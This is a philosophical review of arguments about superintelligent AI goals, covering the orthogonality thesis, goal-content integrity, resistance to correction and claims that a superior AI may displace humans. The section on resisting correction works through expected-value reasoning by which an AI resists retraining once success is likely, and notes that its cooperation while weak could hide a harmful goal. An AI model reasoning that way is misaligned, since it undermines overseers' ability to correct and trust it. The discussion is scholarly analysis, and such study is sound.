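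If both premises refer to general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because people reflect on their goals and change them. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips could come to find this strange and stop. Müller and Cannon see no reason why an AI that greatly exceeded humans in almost every mental ability should be unable to do the same.

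If both premises use instrumental intelligence, the first becomes the problem. Programs such as AlphaZero already play Go and chess far better than any human, and they endanger nobody, because they consider only moves on the board. A Go program that threatened humanity would have to look beyond the board, like Omohundro's chess robot. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A dangerous AI would have to think like the general. They ask why a machine that could take such a wide view would never consider whether winning at Go is important.

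Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved Go program called AlphaGo+++. People who fear such a system expect it to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't expect it to work out that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that dominating the world would make others suffer. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to assume that the system could have the first two thoughts but not the other two.

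### Judging a goal by its own standard

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), which argues that the case for danger needs only instrumental intelligence. He considers four reasons a superintelligence might keep pursuing a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on the goal, or able to but never do so. It might also reflect on the goal without revising it, or revise it without acting on the new one.

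Häggström argues that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do whatever humans can. He also argues that it would act on any new goal it adopted, because an AI's goal just is what it acts to achieve. He is unsure how often it would reflect, but his main argument is that reflection would rarely lead it to change its mind.

An agent needs a standard to compare two goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it judges both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to. Its present goal will almost always lead to more.

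An AI can sometimes have good reason to give up its goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser, along with all the paperclips it can find, unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser should agree, because giving up its goal would lead to more paperclips than keeping it.

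Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider any thought that a human can, but greater intelligence should make it less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" just means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when the number of wins is the same, and a Go player as intelligent as AlphaGo+++ would know this.

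That answer depends on reading "better" as "better for my goal", which Müller and Cannon would not accept. But Häggström can answer their charge of arbitrariness without that reading. AlphaGo+++ could easily accept the factual claim that world domination would make people suffer, but it would change its plans for that reason only if it also cared about suffering. It considers its electricity supply as well as the board because electricity affects whether it wins, but whether Go is worth playing usually has no effect on that. So a machine could take a very wide view of the world and still have a principled reason to keep its goal.

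Müller and Cannon are right about the narrower claim that we can't predict from the orthogonality thesis alone what a broadly intelligent machine would do with its goal. They also accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and that existential risk from AI is worth investigating in case they are wrong.

If reflection always uses the goals an agent already has, we need another explanation of how people change their goals. A contributor to an online discussion, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, suggests that people who reason about ethics are weighing their desires against each other. Those desires come from instincts, many of them social, and reasoning can't create a wholly new desire. On this account, the adult who lets the child win already wanted the child to be happy.

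Häggström thinks people change their goals so readily partly because they are confused about what they want. He compares an AI with a clear final goal to an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. The comparison supports him less than it seems to, because many addicts wish they didn't want the drug. They judge that desire by their other desires. An AI with several goals could do the same, but an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no other goal to judge it by.

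### Understanding morality without caring about it

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung puts the reply to Müller and Cannon more simply. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, and moral reasoning is an ability, not a goal. So, as Dung points out, a superintelligence might give the best answers to moral questions and write the best ethics papers, and still not want to do what it knew to be right.

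Dung considers an objection from the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, developers might not be able to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence, and highly intelligent systems would tend to be moral by default. Dung replies that this objection still concerns only abilities.

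This argument seems too quick. Responding to someone's pain can mean caring about it as well as noticing it. If the kind of training that produces broad competence also tends to produce some concern for others, superintelligent systems may usually care about people, even though uncaring ones are possible. Whether training does this is an empirical question, and Dung offers some evidence against it. In reinforcement learning, developers specify a reward and the system learns to collect as much of it as it can. Developers can train a system to collect almost any reward very well, including the score in a video game. Some systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely, gathering points, instead of playing the game as their designers wanted.

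Dung leaves open whether developers could train an AI to solve a wide range of real-world problems using any reward they chose. He is also unsure whether his reasoning applies to systems trained in other ways. The video-game cases are weaker evidence about language models, because these models first learn by predicting human writing, and developers usually add reinforcement learning afterwards.

This dispute reflects an older one about reason, which the philosopher David Chalmers applied to superintelligence in *The Singularity* (2010). On a Humean view, an agent with any level of intelligence and rationality can have any values, while on a Kantian view, some values are more rational than others. Müller and Cannon summarise Kant's position as the view that more rational agents have better insight into what is moral and a stronger motivation to act on it.

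On the Humean view, a superintelligence will be good only if it starts with suitable goals or acquires them in some way other than by reasoning. Kantians think a machine could correct a harmful goal by reasoning well enough, provided it was rational in Kant's sense. But Chalmers grants that a machine could be superintelligent in a purely instrumental sense, so even a Kantian could fear an AI that was very good at planning but didn't reason about which goals it should have.

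### Learning what the goal is

The philosopher Steve Petersen thinks an AI might have to think about what its goal means, because most goals are too vague to pursue otherwise. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), he starts from Bostrom's paperclip maximiser and asks what counts as a paperclip. Do staples count, or clips that are too small to hold paper or would snap when used? If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, a machine that turned all the paper and all the people into "paperclips" would be failing at its task.

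Programmers can't answer all these questions in advance, so the AI will have to work out some of the answers itself. Bostrom agrees that an AI would have to learn complicated human values. One method he favours is for the AI to divide its confidence among many possible utility functions and choose the act with the best weighted average:

Value(*a*) = Σ P(*U*) × EU(*a*, *U*)

Here P(*U*) is how confident the AI is that *U* is the right utility function, and EU(*a*, *U*) is the expected utility of act *a* if *U* is right.

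Petersen describes a difficulty he calls "Hume's dilemma". If an AI revises its final goal because the goal fails to meet some standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal. If it revises the goal without a standard, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Yet people do seem to learn what they ultimately want. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, we think his goals have improved.

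Petersen's solution is to use coherence as the standard. A coherent agent adjusts its beliefs and goals until they fit together, and treats none of them as fixed. For example, it can't keep a goal that both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres long. Coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but, in his view, too formal to be a goal itself.

He then argues from coherence to ethics in four steps:

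1. *A coherent agent cooperates with its future selves.* Sharon Street imagines a woman called Hortense, who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays, like the man in Parfit's example. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her there. Petersen thinks she seems less like one agent with odd tastes than like two agents at war.
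2. *For software, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant.* Programs can split, copy themselves and exchange memories. Bostrom suggests that we might do better to identify such agents by the goals they share over time, which he calls "teleological threads".
3. *The thread also runs backwards.* The AI's designers directed it towards their goals, just as it directs its successors towards its own. To learn its own goal, it therefore has to learn theirs.
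4. *The designers' goals are connected to everyone else's.* The AI ends up looking for coherence among all these goals, and Petersen thinks that this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

If this is right, even an AI built by someone who wanted to kill her former boss could become an ideally ethical reasoner.

Petersen's argument is most open to doubt where it moves from an AI's successors back to its designers. Petersen finds the other main ideas in Bostrom's work but describes this step as his own addition. An AI directs its successors towards its goal because doing so gets it more of what it wants now. It gets nothing by serving its predecessors' goals unless it already wants to serve them. Similarly, natural selection shaped humans to reproduce, but people who understand this still use contraception.

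An AI that was unsure what its goal was might treat its designers' intentions as the best available evidence. That would be reasonable if its standard for the right goal already referred to what they intended, but then the designers would have done much of the work of making it safe before it began to reason.

Coherence could also leave an agent indifferent or hostile to others. Kant and Korsgaard hoped to derive ethics from the consistency of an agent's will, but Allan Gibbard objected that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could seek to cause as much suffering as possible. Petersen accepts that the Kantian claim is highly controversial, so he relies on the further claims about identity. Those claims might not rule out a coherent Caligula either, because he could learn all about his victims' goals and use the knowledge to hurt them more.

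Uncertainty about its goal doesn't guarantee that an AI will spare humans. Suppose an AI is 95 per cent confident that only useful paperclips count and 5 per cent confident that any clip-shaped object does. Leaving people alone would achieve 10 units on either reading. Turning everything, including people, into clips would achieve nothing on the first reading and 1,000 units on the second. The probability-weighted average is 10 for leaving people alone and 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 for turning everything into clips. An AI that maximises this average would destroy everyone, although it is almost sure that this would be worthless. A different way of comparing units between the two readings could reverse the result, and the formula for the average doesn't specify which to use.

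Petersen admits that an AI might have a goal simple enough to specify completely, such as making as many objects as possible from one alloy in one exact shape. Such an AI would have nothing to learn about its goal, and "we would still be in serious trouble". He estimates a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, which is substantial, but he says it would be foolish to rely on it.

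### If there are moral facts

People who believe in objective moral truth may hope for something more direct. Perhaps a superintelligence would discover what really matters, just as it would discover new physics, and act accordingly. Häggström calls this hope the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because three things all have to be true:

- *Moral realism:* there are objective facts about what is right and wrong.
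- *Moral knowledge:* any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
- *Motivation:* any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows these facts will act on them.

Häggström is sceptical, but he accepts that if all three were true, most of his argument about the paperclip maximiser would fail. He had argued that if an AI abandons paperclips for something worthier, its goal was never simply to maximise paperclips. He now concedes that this argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent could have a stable goal of that kind, which the moral realist denies.

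Moral internalism is the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45 per cent towards the opposite view. If opinions on realism and internalism were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both views. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true figure is probably lower. Many internalists also limit their claim to people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might be neither.

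Even the strongest form of internalism offers less protection from a harmful AI than it seems to. Dung gives the example of an amoralist, a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists accept that someone like this could exist, but deny that he sincerely judges that he ought to act. In their view, he is using moral words without fully meaning them, or doesn't fully grasp the concepts. They would have to say the same of an AI that called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, but that would not make its victims any better off.

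It is therefore hard to show that intelligence alone would give an AI both moral knowledge and moral motivation. If knowing that killing is wrong includes being moved not to kill, an AI that isn't moved doesn't know it, however intelligent it is. Otherwise, an AI can know that killing is wrong and kill anyway. To solve this problem, a realist would have to show that an agent can't become superintelligent without caring about morality, which is something like Railton's hypothesis.

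The true morality might also require harming humans. Bostrom considers the possibility that it is hedonistic utilitarianism, which tells agents to create as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on this theory would turn whatever matter it could into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very inefficient by this measure, so it would kill us all to make more hedonium.

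Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, although they don't advocate it and add that extinction might not involve harming anyone. If an AI reached this conclusion and was right, reason would license elimination in the strongest sense, by justifying it. Dung says that in that case we probably ought not to resist.

Bostrom suggests a compromise for humans who can still choose the AI's values. They could let it turn almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium and keep the Milky Way for themselves and other animals. An AI that cared only about total pleasure would not choose this itself, because every star it left to humans would mean less pleasure.

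Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with one possibility between the orthogonality thesis and the realist's hope. Armstrong suggested thinking of an AI's goal as something that changes as the AI reflects and may eventually become stable. The orthogonality thesis allows almost any stable goal, while the realist view holds that every AI would reach the same one. If there were instead a moderate number of stable goals, some good for humans and some bad, developers would need to give the AI an initial goal close to a good one. The initial goal would then matter a great deal, even if the AI later revised it.

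### Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goal

One of Bostrom's five instrumental goals is to keep one's final goal, so that one's future self will still work towards it. He calls this "goal-content integrity" and thinks that for software, which can survive through copies of itself, it is in a sense even more fundamental than survival.

The argument depends on which goal the agent uses to evaluate its future. Suppose the pi machine could replace its goal with counting to ten. It would then calculate no more digits, instead of the 10 trillion it would calculate if it kept its present goal. Switching is therefore much worse by its present goal, even though it would easily achieve the new one. Bostrom has in mind an agent that uses its present goal. An agent that judged each possible future by the goal it would have then would have reason to give itself the easiest goal it could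 find.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goal. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument appeals only to means-rationality, but they argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

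Suppose the pi machine calculates digits all day on Monday, drops its goal on Monday night and does nothing on Tuesday. It took the means to its goal for as long as it had the goal, so it doesn't seem to have broken a rule of means-ends reasoning at any point. This fits the wide-scope version of the instrumental principle, which lets an agent comply either by taking the means or by giving up the goal.

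An obvious reply is that the machine makes a mistake on Monday night, when it decides to drop its goal. It still has the goal at that point, and it knows that dropping it will result in far fewer digits. Keeping the goal is a means to achieving it, and the machine fails to take that means.

Southan, Ward and Semler answer that a machine that abandons its goal fails to achieve it only afterwards, when it no longer has the goal. But someone can be irrational about means long before the failure happens. Suppose a woman intends to leave her money to a hospital and knows that she must sign a will to do so, but never gets round to it. The hospital loses the money only after her death, when she no longer intends anything, yet she was irrational while she was alive.

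The will example is convincing because the woman's goal is about what happens in the world, whether or not she is there to want it. Other desires are different. A hungry person wants food but has no reason to make sure she will still be hungry tomorrow. If a pill would take away her hunger without harming her, she could take it and lose nothing she cares about.

The pi machine's goal is like the woman's. The expected utility formula scores every option by the number of digits, including the option of dropping the goal. Dropping it scores badly unless something makes up for the loss, as the heap of paperclips does in Häggström's story. So Bostrom's claim holds for agents that evaluate the whole future by their present goal, but not for agents whose goals work like hunger. The definition of a final goal doesn't determine which kind of goal an AI will have.

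Choosing to drop a goal is also different from losing it. On Monday a man may want to learn the violin, and on Tuesday he may find that he no longer does. If he did nothing on Monday to cause this and had no reason to expect it, he broke no rule of means-ends reasoning, even if his goal had been like the woman's.

The timing problem is about what rationality requires, so it doesn't predict that an AI would abandon its goal. An agent is usually more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps it, and it may keep the goal for that reason even if dropping it wouldn't be irrational. Gallow, who doubts much of the rest of Bostrom's case, also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires.

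### The motive to resist correction

When developers find that an AI has a harmful goal, they can retrain it to have a better one. An AI that judges the future by its present goal has a reason to resist, but whether it should depends on how likely resistance is to work. Suppose the pi machine expects to calculate 10 trillion digits with its present goal and 2 trillion if its developers retrain it to leave more electricity for the city. Trying to resist would reduce its total by 1 trillion digits, whether or not it succeeded. If resistance has a 10 per cent chance of working, the expected gain is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 trillion, which is less than the 1 trillion lost, so the machine should let them retrain it. If the chance rises to 20 per cent, the expected gain is 1.6 trillion, and it should resist. Developers who saw it cooperate while it was weak could easily conclude, wrongly, that its goal was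 harmless.

The calculation can change if the machine has other goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* makes the same point about self-preservation. Suppose the pi machine also wanted its developers to stay in control, and counted any resistance as a loss of 10 trillion digits. It would not resist this correction, because it could gain at most 8 trillion digits by resisting.

If Southan, Ward and Semler are right, developers can build an AI that lets people change its goal without making it irrational. If their critics are right, developers can still do this, but they have to make accepting correction one of the AI's goals, or give it goals that cover only the time during which it has them.

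An AI that was still learning its goal, like the one Petersen describes, might instead accept correction as information about what its goal had been all along. Suppose such an AI has a plan worth 10 if it has understood its goal correctly and −100 if it hasn't, and it is 95 per cent confident that it has. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. If it lets its developers stop the plan, and they always know when to, the expected value is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5, so it does better by leaving them in control.

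This reason weakens as the AI becomes more confident and disappears if it becomes certain. It also depends on the quality of the developers' judgment. If they always stopped a bad plan but also stopped a good one 60 per cent of the time, leaving them in control would be worth only 0.95 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.8, which is less than 4.5. Such an AI might welcome correction while learning and begin to resist once it thought it understood its goal better than its developers did.

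## The argument that a more capable being matters more

An AI, or a person arguing on its behalf, might claim that the AI's interests should come first because it is the superior being. This differs from the reasoning of an AI that resists correction because it wants to compute more digits of pi, which involves no claim about its developers' worth.

*AGI will know*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a popular version of this claim. It argues that a highly rational AI would notice that people misjudge probabilities and decide before they look for reasons, and would have to conclude that people are inferior. Readers replied that this mixes facts with a value judgement. An AI could know that people are bad at statistics and break agreements, but it would learn nothing more by calling them inferior. One reader added that a rational agent can serve irrational people, just as a calculator works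 for someone with a foolish plan.

The full argument has four steps:

1. A being's moral importance rises with some capacity, such as intelligence, rationality or depth of experience.
2. An advanced AI has more of this capacity than any human.
3. So the AI matters more than any human.
4. So it may displace or kill humans when its interests conflict with theirs.

The argument combines a factual claim about the AI's capacities with two moral premises: that importance rises with capacity, and that a more important being may displace a less important one. Instrumental rationality supplies neither premise. Even if the pi machine proved that it reasons a million times better than its engineers, the proof would not show whether it is permitted to take their electricity.

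Philosophers have mostly discussed these premises in connection with animals and enhanced humans. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) finds very little work on beings far more capable than us, and that work concerns advanced alien civilisations.

### Whether worth rises with ability

The philosopher Shelly Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, argues that moral status comes in degrees. He reasons that the features that give a being moral status, such as its psychological capacities, vary in degree, so unless there is some special explanation, we should expect beings with more of these features to count for more. A person's pain would then matter more than an equally bad pain in a pig. Kagan contrasts this with unitarianism, the view that equal pains count equally whoever feels them.

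Kagan accepts that there could be "superior beings" with a higher status than ours, and finds the idea humbling but not unacceptable. He would therefore grant that an AI with enough of the right capacities would matter more than we do. But he doesn't think a higher status entitles a being to treat those below it however it likes. He holds that animals count for less than people but still for far too much to justify how we treat them, which he calls a moral horror.

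Suppose an AI's interests count ten times as much as a human's. Taking a human's electricity would raise the AI's welfare by 1 unit and lower the human's by 50. The AI's weighted gain is 10, less than the human's loss of 50, so the human should keep the electricity. The AI's status would change this conclusion only if the human's loss were less than ten times the AI's gain.

Ouyang (2024) explains Kagan's main argument against unitarianism, the view that animals have the same moral status as people, in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*. Most animals have much lower welfare than people, so if unitarianism were true, a principle of reducing inequality would require us to spend most of our resources on them. Kagan finds this absurd. Ouyang suspects that his reaction is a bias of the powerful, because an ancient Chinese emperor would also have found it absurd to give most of his wealth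 to his subjects. Powerless people can sometimes correct such a bias by protesting or rebelling, but animals can't. *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020), a review of Kagan's book, also concludes that moral status may not be hierarchical.

A superintelligence that found it absurd to share with humans would have the same reason to distrust that reaction. If it had the same moral status as humans but was much better off, a principle of reducing inequality would favour giving resources to humans.

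Kagan's view also implies that some human adults count for slightly less than others, because adults differ in memory and reasoning and status rises with these capacities. Kagan replies that the differences in status are small enough to ignore in practice. Ouyang objects that most people think adults don't differ in status at all, not just that we should overlook the differences. Kagan also argues that moral rules have to suit what people are able to know and willing to do. That might justify treating all adults as equals, but an AI that could measure everyone's abilities precisely would have less need of such a rule.

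### Equality above a threshold

A threshold view avoids this problem. On this view, everyone with enough of the relevant capacities has the same moral status, even if some have much more than others. The philosopher Allen Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold of this kind, so on his account improving a person's mind can't raise their moral status.

The political philosopher John Rawls held a similar view of citizenship, which *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) applies to AI. For Rawls, a person is someone with two "moral powers": a sense of justice, which is the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and be moved to act on them, and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life. Everyone who has both powers to the "requisite minimum degree" is an equal citizen, so a genius gets no more basic rights than anyone else.

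Kagan objects to views on which status stops rising in the normal human range, because it is hard to see why differences in ability should matter everywhere except there. A Rawlsian could answer that the threshold marks a specific ability, the ability to cooperate with others on fair terms. A lawyer may understand a contract far better than her client does, but she gains no extra rights under it if both understand it well enough to agree to it.

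There might be a second threshold above ours that only a superintelligence could reach. Someone who believes this has to say what such a being could do that would change its moral claims. Doing the same things we do, only faster or better, would not be enough.

Even then, humans need not lose any rights. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which moral status could come in degrees. All beings with moral status might have the same protections, but those protections would count for more in beings with higher status. Or beings of different status might have different kinds of protection, such as a requirement that others get their consent. In the second case, an AI could have protections that humans lack without humans losing any of theirs. The paper also cites the philosopher David Wendler, who denies that any property raises a being's moral status.

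### Intelligence, feeling and personhood

People who make this argument often choose intelligence as the capacity that matters, because that is where an advanced AI would most clearly surpass us. But few people think that intelligence determines the worth of a human life. A commenter on another forum post, *It's OK to be biased towards humans*, asks whether a genius who killed a person of average intelligence should go free. If not, defenders of the argument need to explain why a larger difference in intelligence would make killing permissible.

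Many philosophers think that moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. On this view, it is much less certain that a more capable AI would matter more than we do, because it could outperform people at every task and feel nothing. The argument then risks the kind of ambiguity that Müller and Cannon found in the case for AI danger. Its conclusion doesn't follow if we use intelligence to show that the AI is superior but sentience to explain why superiority matters.

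If sentience is necessary for moral status, an AI that felt nothing would have none, however intelligent it was. It would matter less than a mouse, and killing humans to make room for it would benefit nobody.

A sentient AI might not have deeper experiences than ours either. Shulman and Bostrom (*Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, 2020) point out that much of the human brain processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem just as aware as sighted people and have the same moral status. So a mind can do a lot of extra processing without mattering more.

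Some philosophers think a being can have moral status without sentience. According to Ouyang, Kagan thinks it is enough for a being to have preferences about how its life should go. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI with no feelings could have both of Rawls's moral powers and so be a person, with the same moral status as a human. They don't think current systems have these powers, or that future models will acquire them unless developers deliberately build them in.

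They describe four responses to this conclusion. We could add a sentience requirement to Rawls's account, abandon the account, give AI persons the same rights and duties as humans, or accept them as persons but rethink what persons owe one another. They tentatively favour the last, because AI persons would differ from us in what makes them the same individual over time and what they need to survive. For example, deleting one of a thousand identical copies might not wrong an AI in the way killing wrongs a human.

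If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right, an AI could be our equal without feeling anything, but its greater intelligence would not place it above us. The pi machine probably wouldn't qualify as a person. It can work out what fair cooperation would involve, but it cannot be moved by fairness because it cares only about digits.

### The utility monster

Even a being with the same moral status as ours could have a very large claim on resources. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", which gain far more from any sacrifice of others than those others lose. Utilitarianism, the theory that we should bring about as much welfare as possible, seems to require us to sacrifice everyone to them. Nozick thought this counted against the theory.

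Shulman and Bostrom think AI could make such beings real. They distinguish a *super-patient*, whose moral status is higher than a human's, from a *super-beneficiary*, which gets far more welfare than a human from the same resources. They focus on super-beneficiaries because many people deny that any being could have a higher moral status than a human's.

A digital mind could become a super-beneficiary in several ways. It might need very little energy, so that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. It might think thousands of times faster than we do, and so live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Its designers could give it more intense pleasures than ours. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because an animal caught in a fire can lose all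 its chances of reproducing within moments, while no single meal matters so much. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, designers could create a mind that wants only for someone to press a certain red button at least once.

Digital minds could also copy themselves very quickly. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a forum commentary, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the moral weight of a population with that of its members, because a large population may outweigh humans even if none of its members does. If each digital mind mattered as much as a person, a trillion of them could have a greater combined claim than eight billion people, but that wouldn't support the view that one AI matters more than one human.

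Large numbers of digital minds could still cause serious problems for human institutions. If a government paid an equal basic income to every human and every digital mind, the payment would have to fall below what a human needs to live on as the digital minds multiplied. If every mind also had a vote, digital minds would soon control the tax system and property law. To prevent this, humans would have to treat digital minds unequally or limit their reproduction. Shulman and Bostrom think such limits could be fair, since we would probably restrict human reproduction too if people could produce a baby every few minutes.

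### Replacing people and adding new ones

Suppose an island's power supply can support either 100 humans, each with a welfare of 50, or 1,000 digital minds, each with a welfare of 80. The humans' total welfare would be 100 × 50 = 5,000, and the digital minds' would be 1,000 × 80 = 80,000. If only total welfare matters, we should replace the humans. The same follows if only average welfare matters, because it would rise from 50 to 80.

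The verdict changes if people have rights. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient and use his organs to save five others. If the islanders have a similar right not to be killed, nobody may kill them to produce more welfare. Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories based on duties and rights allow us to give away our own resources but forbid us to redistribute other people's. On such a theory, the islanders may give up their power supply, but an AI may not take it.

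The verdict may also change because the digital minds don't exist yet. If we leave the islanders alone, no digital mind suffers or misses anything, while replacement takes everything that 100 actual people have. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality is about making people happy rather than creating more happy people. If he was right, the 80,000 units of welfare give us no reason to create the digital minds.

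A strict version of Narveson's view is hard to accept because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, it implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. A milder version gives extra weight to people who already exist. In this example, the islanders would lose 5,000 units and the new minds would gain 80,000, so the loss would outweigh the gain only if each unit lost by an islander counted for more than 16 units gained by a new mind.

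*Eigenism* (2026) gives another argument against replacement, which is that welfare has moral weight only if it is connected to the lives and communities that already exist. Its example is an AI population so large that its total happiness exceeds ours, although each member is barely happy. Many interchangeable AI agents would therefore add much less than the total suggests. But the proposal also gives the most weight to individuals who bring something irreplaceable to their community, which could make unusual people count for more than ordinary ones.

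Once the digital minds exist, Narveson's view no longer protects the islanders. Suppose the 1,000 minds are already running on a small power supply of their own, with a welfare of 40 each, and the islanders' power would raise this to 80. If the power were transferred, existing minds would gain 40,000 units of welfare and existing humans would lose 5,000. Shulman and Bostrom say that on a simple utilitarian view, we should then give super-beneficiaries everything and let humanity perish, unless we were still useful to them. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to appeal to rights, the wrong of killing, or some other value besides total welfare.

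Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. For a utilitarian, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving everything to the super-beneficiaries. For humans, it might be at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world so much richer.

An AI that was certain of utilitarianism would reject this compromise and Bostrom's idea of sparing the Milky Way, but slight doubt could change its choice. Suppose it is 99 per cent confident that only total welfare matters, and gives 1 per cent to a view on which exterminating humanity would be as bad as losing a tenth of the value of the whole future. On average, taking everything would gain about 0.01 per cent of that value and lose 0.1 per cent, so the AI should accept the compromise. This calculation assumes that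 we can compare values between moral theories, which is as difficult here as it was for the two meanings of "paperclip".

### Agar's worry about higher beings

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (2013) that "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than ours, are possible and that it would be bad to create them. He is mainly concerned with radically enhanced humans. *The moral status of post-persons* (2013), a commentary on his paper, summarises his worry that post-persons would be justified in sacrificing us both in emergencies and for "supreme opportunities", meaning whenever it would bring them significant benefits. People already reason this way when they experiment on mice to develop medicines for humans.

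Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea that post-persons are possible but denies that creating them must be wrong. His title suggests that the benefits of creating them might make up for the harm. But compensation would not help people whom the post-persons had killed.

Another commentary, *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013), objects that Agar's argument favours ordinary persons. If post-persons mattered more than we do, an impartial observer would have to give their benefits more weight than our losses, and might welcome their creation. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a more modest reading, on which Agar's argument gives humans an agent-relative reason to oppose such beings, one that may not apply to anyone else.

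Agar's conclusion about sacrifice also assumes that a person's rights give way to the interests of any higher being. Our treatment of mice is poor evidence for that assumption, because we may be wrong to treat them as we do. If persons have rights that don't depend on being the highest kind of being, we would keep those rights even if a higher being appeared.

### Welcoming our successors

Some AI researchers think humans should accept being replaced. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), described future robots as humanity's descendants, which would inherit our culture but not our genes. Yudkowsky and Soares report in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI systems took over and killed us all. He thinks it is arrogant to suppose that our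 form of life should last for ever, since we ourselves succeeded earlier forms. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a *New York Times* report that Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that support for succession has been growing. It notes that some supporters explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but still accept that digital species may replace humanity as we know it. Their position is easier to defend than the one Sutton raises in his question. Parents may be glad that their children will outlive them and run the world differently, but that doesn't give the children permission to kill them. The fact that species have replaced one another in the past also doesn't show that it would be right for an AI to replace us.

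Sutton could reply that our reluctance is just favouritism towards our own kind. Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher, defended that favouritism in his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He thought that nothing, including humanity, has special importance to the universe, so no cosmic ranking could place a superior being above us. But humans matter to one another, and he argued that within human life, someone's being human is a reason to help them. Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who decide, after careful thought, that the world would be better without us. He thought the question left for us would be whose side we were on.

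The obvious objection is that racists could ask the same question. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that states help their own citizens more than poorer foreigners, but warn that people have used similar claims of special privilege to justify oppression and the abuse of animals. They also consider the idea that it is acceptable to favour those who share our communities and social lives. That principle might not favour humans, because someone could have closer ties to an AI colleague or assistant than to a stranger on the other side of the world.

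*It's OK to be biased towards humans* accepts that favoring humans is a bias and says that this bias is fine. It warns against basing human worth on a trait like cognition, because anything with more of that trait could then claim our place. But the post also says that some animals have the qualities that make humans worth caring about, and that friendly aliens could have them too, so its case rests on more than species membership.

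Partiality can explain why humans may defend themselves without first proving that they matter more than an AI. The same principle might allow an AI to favour other AIs, though whether it could justify this to humans is a separate question. In either case, partiality has limits. A father may spend his money on his own daughter rather than on a stranger's child, but he may not kill the stranger's child to pay for his daughter's education.

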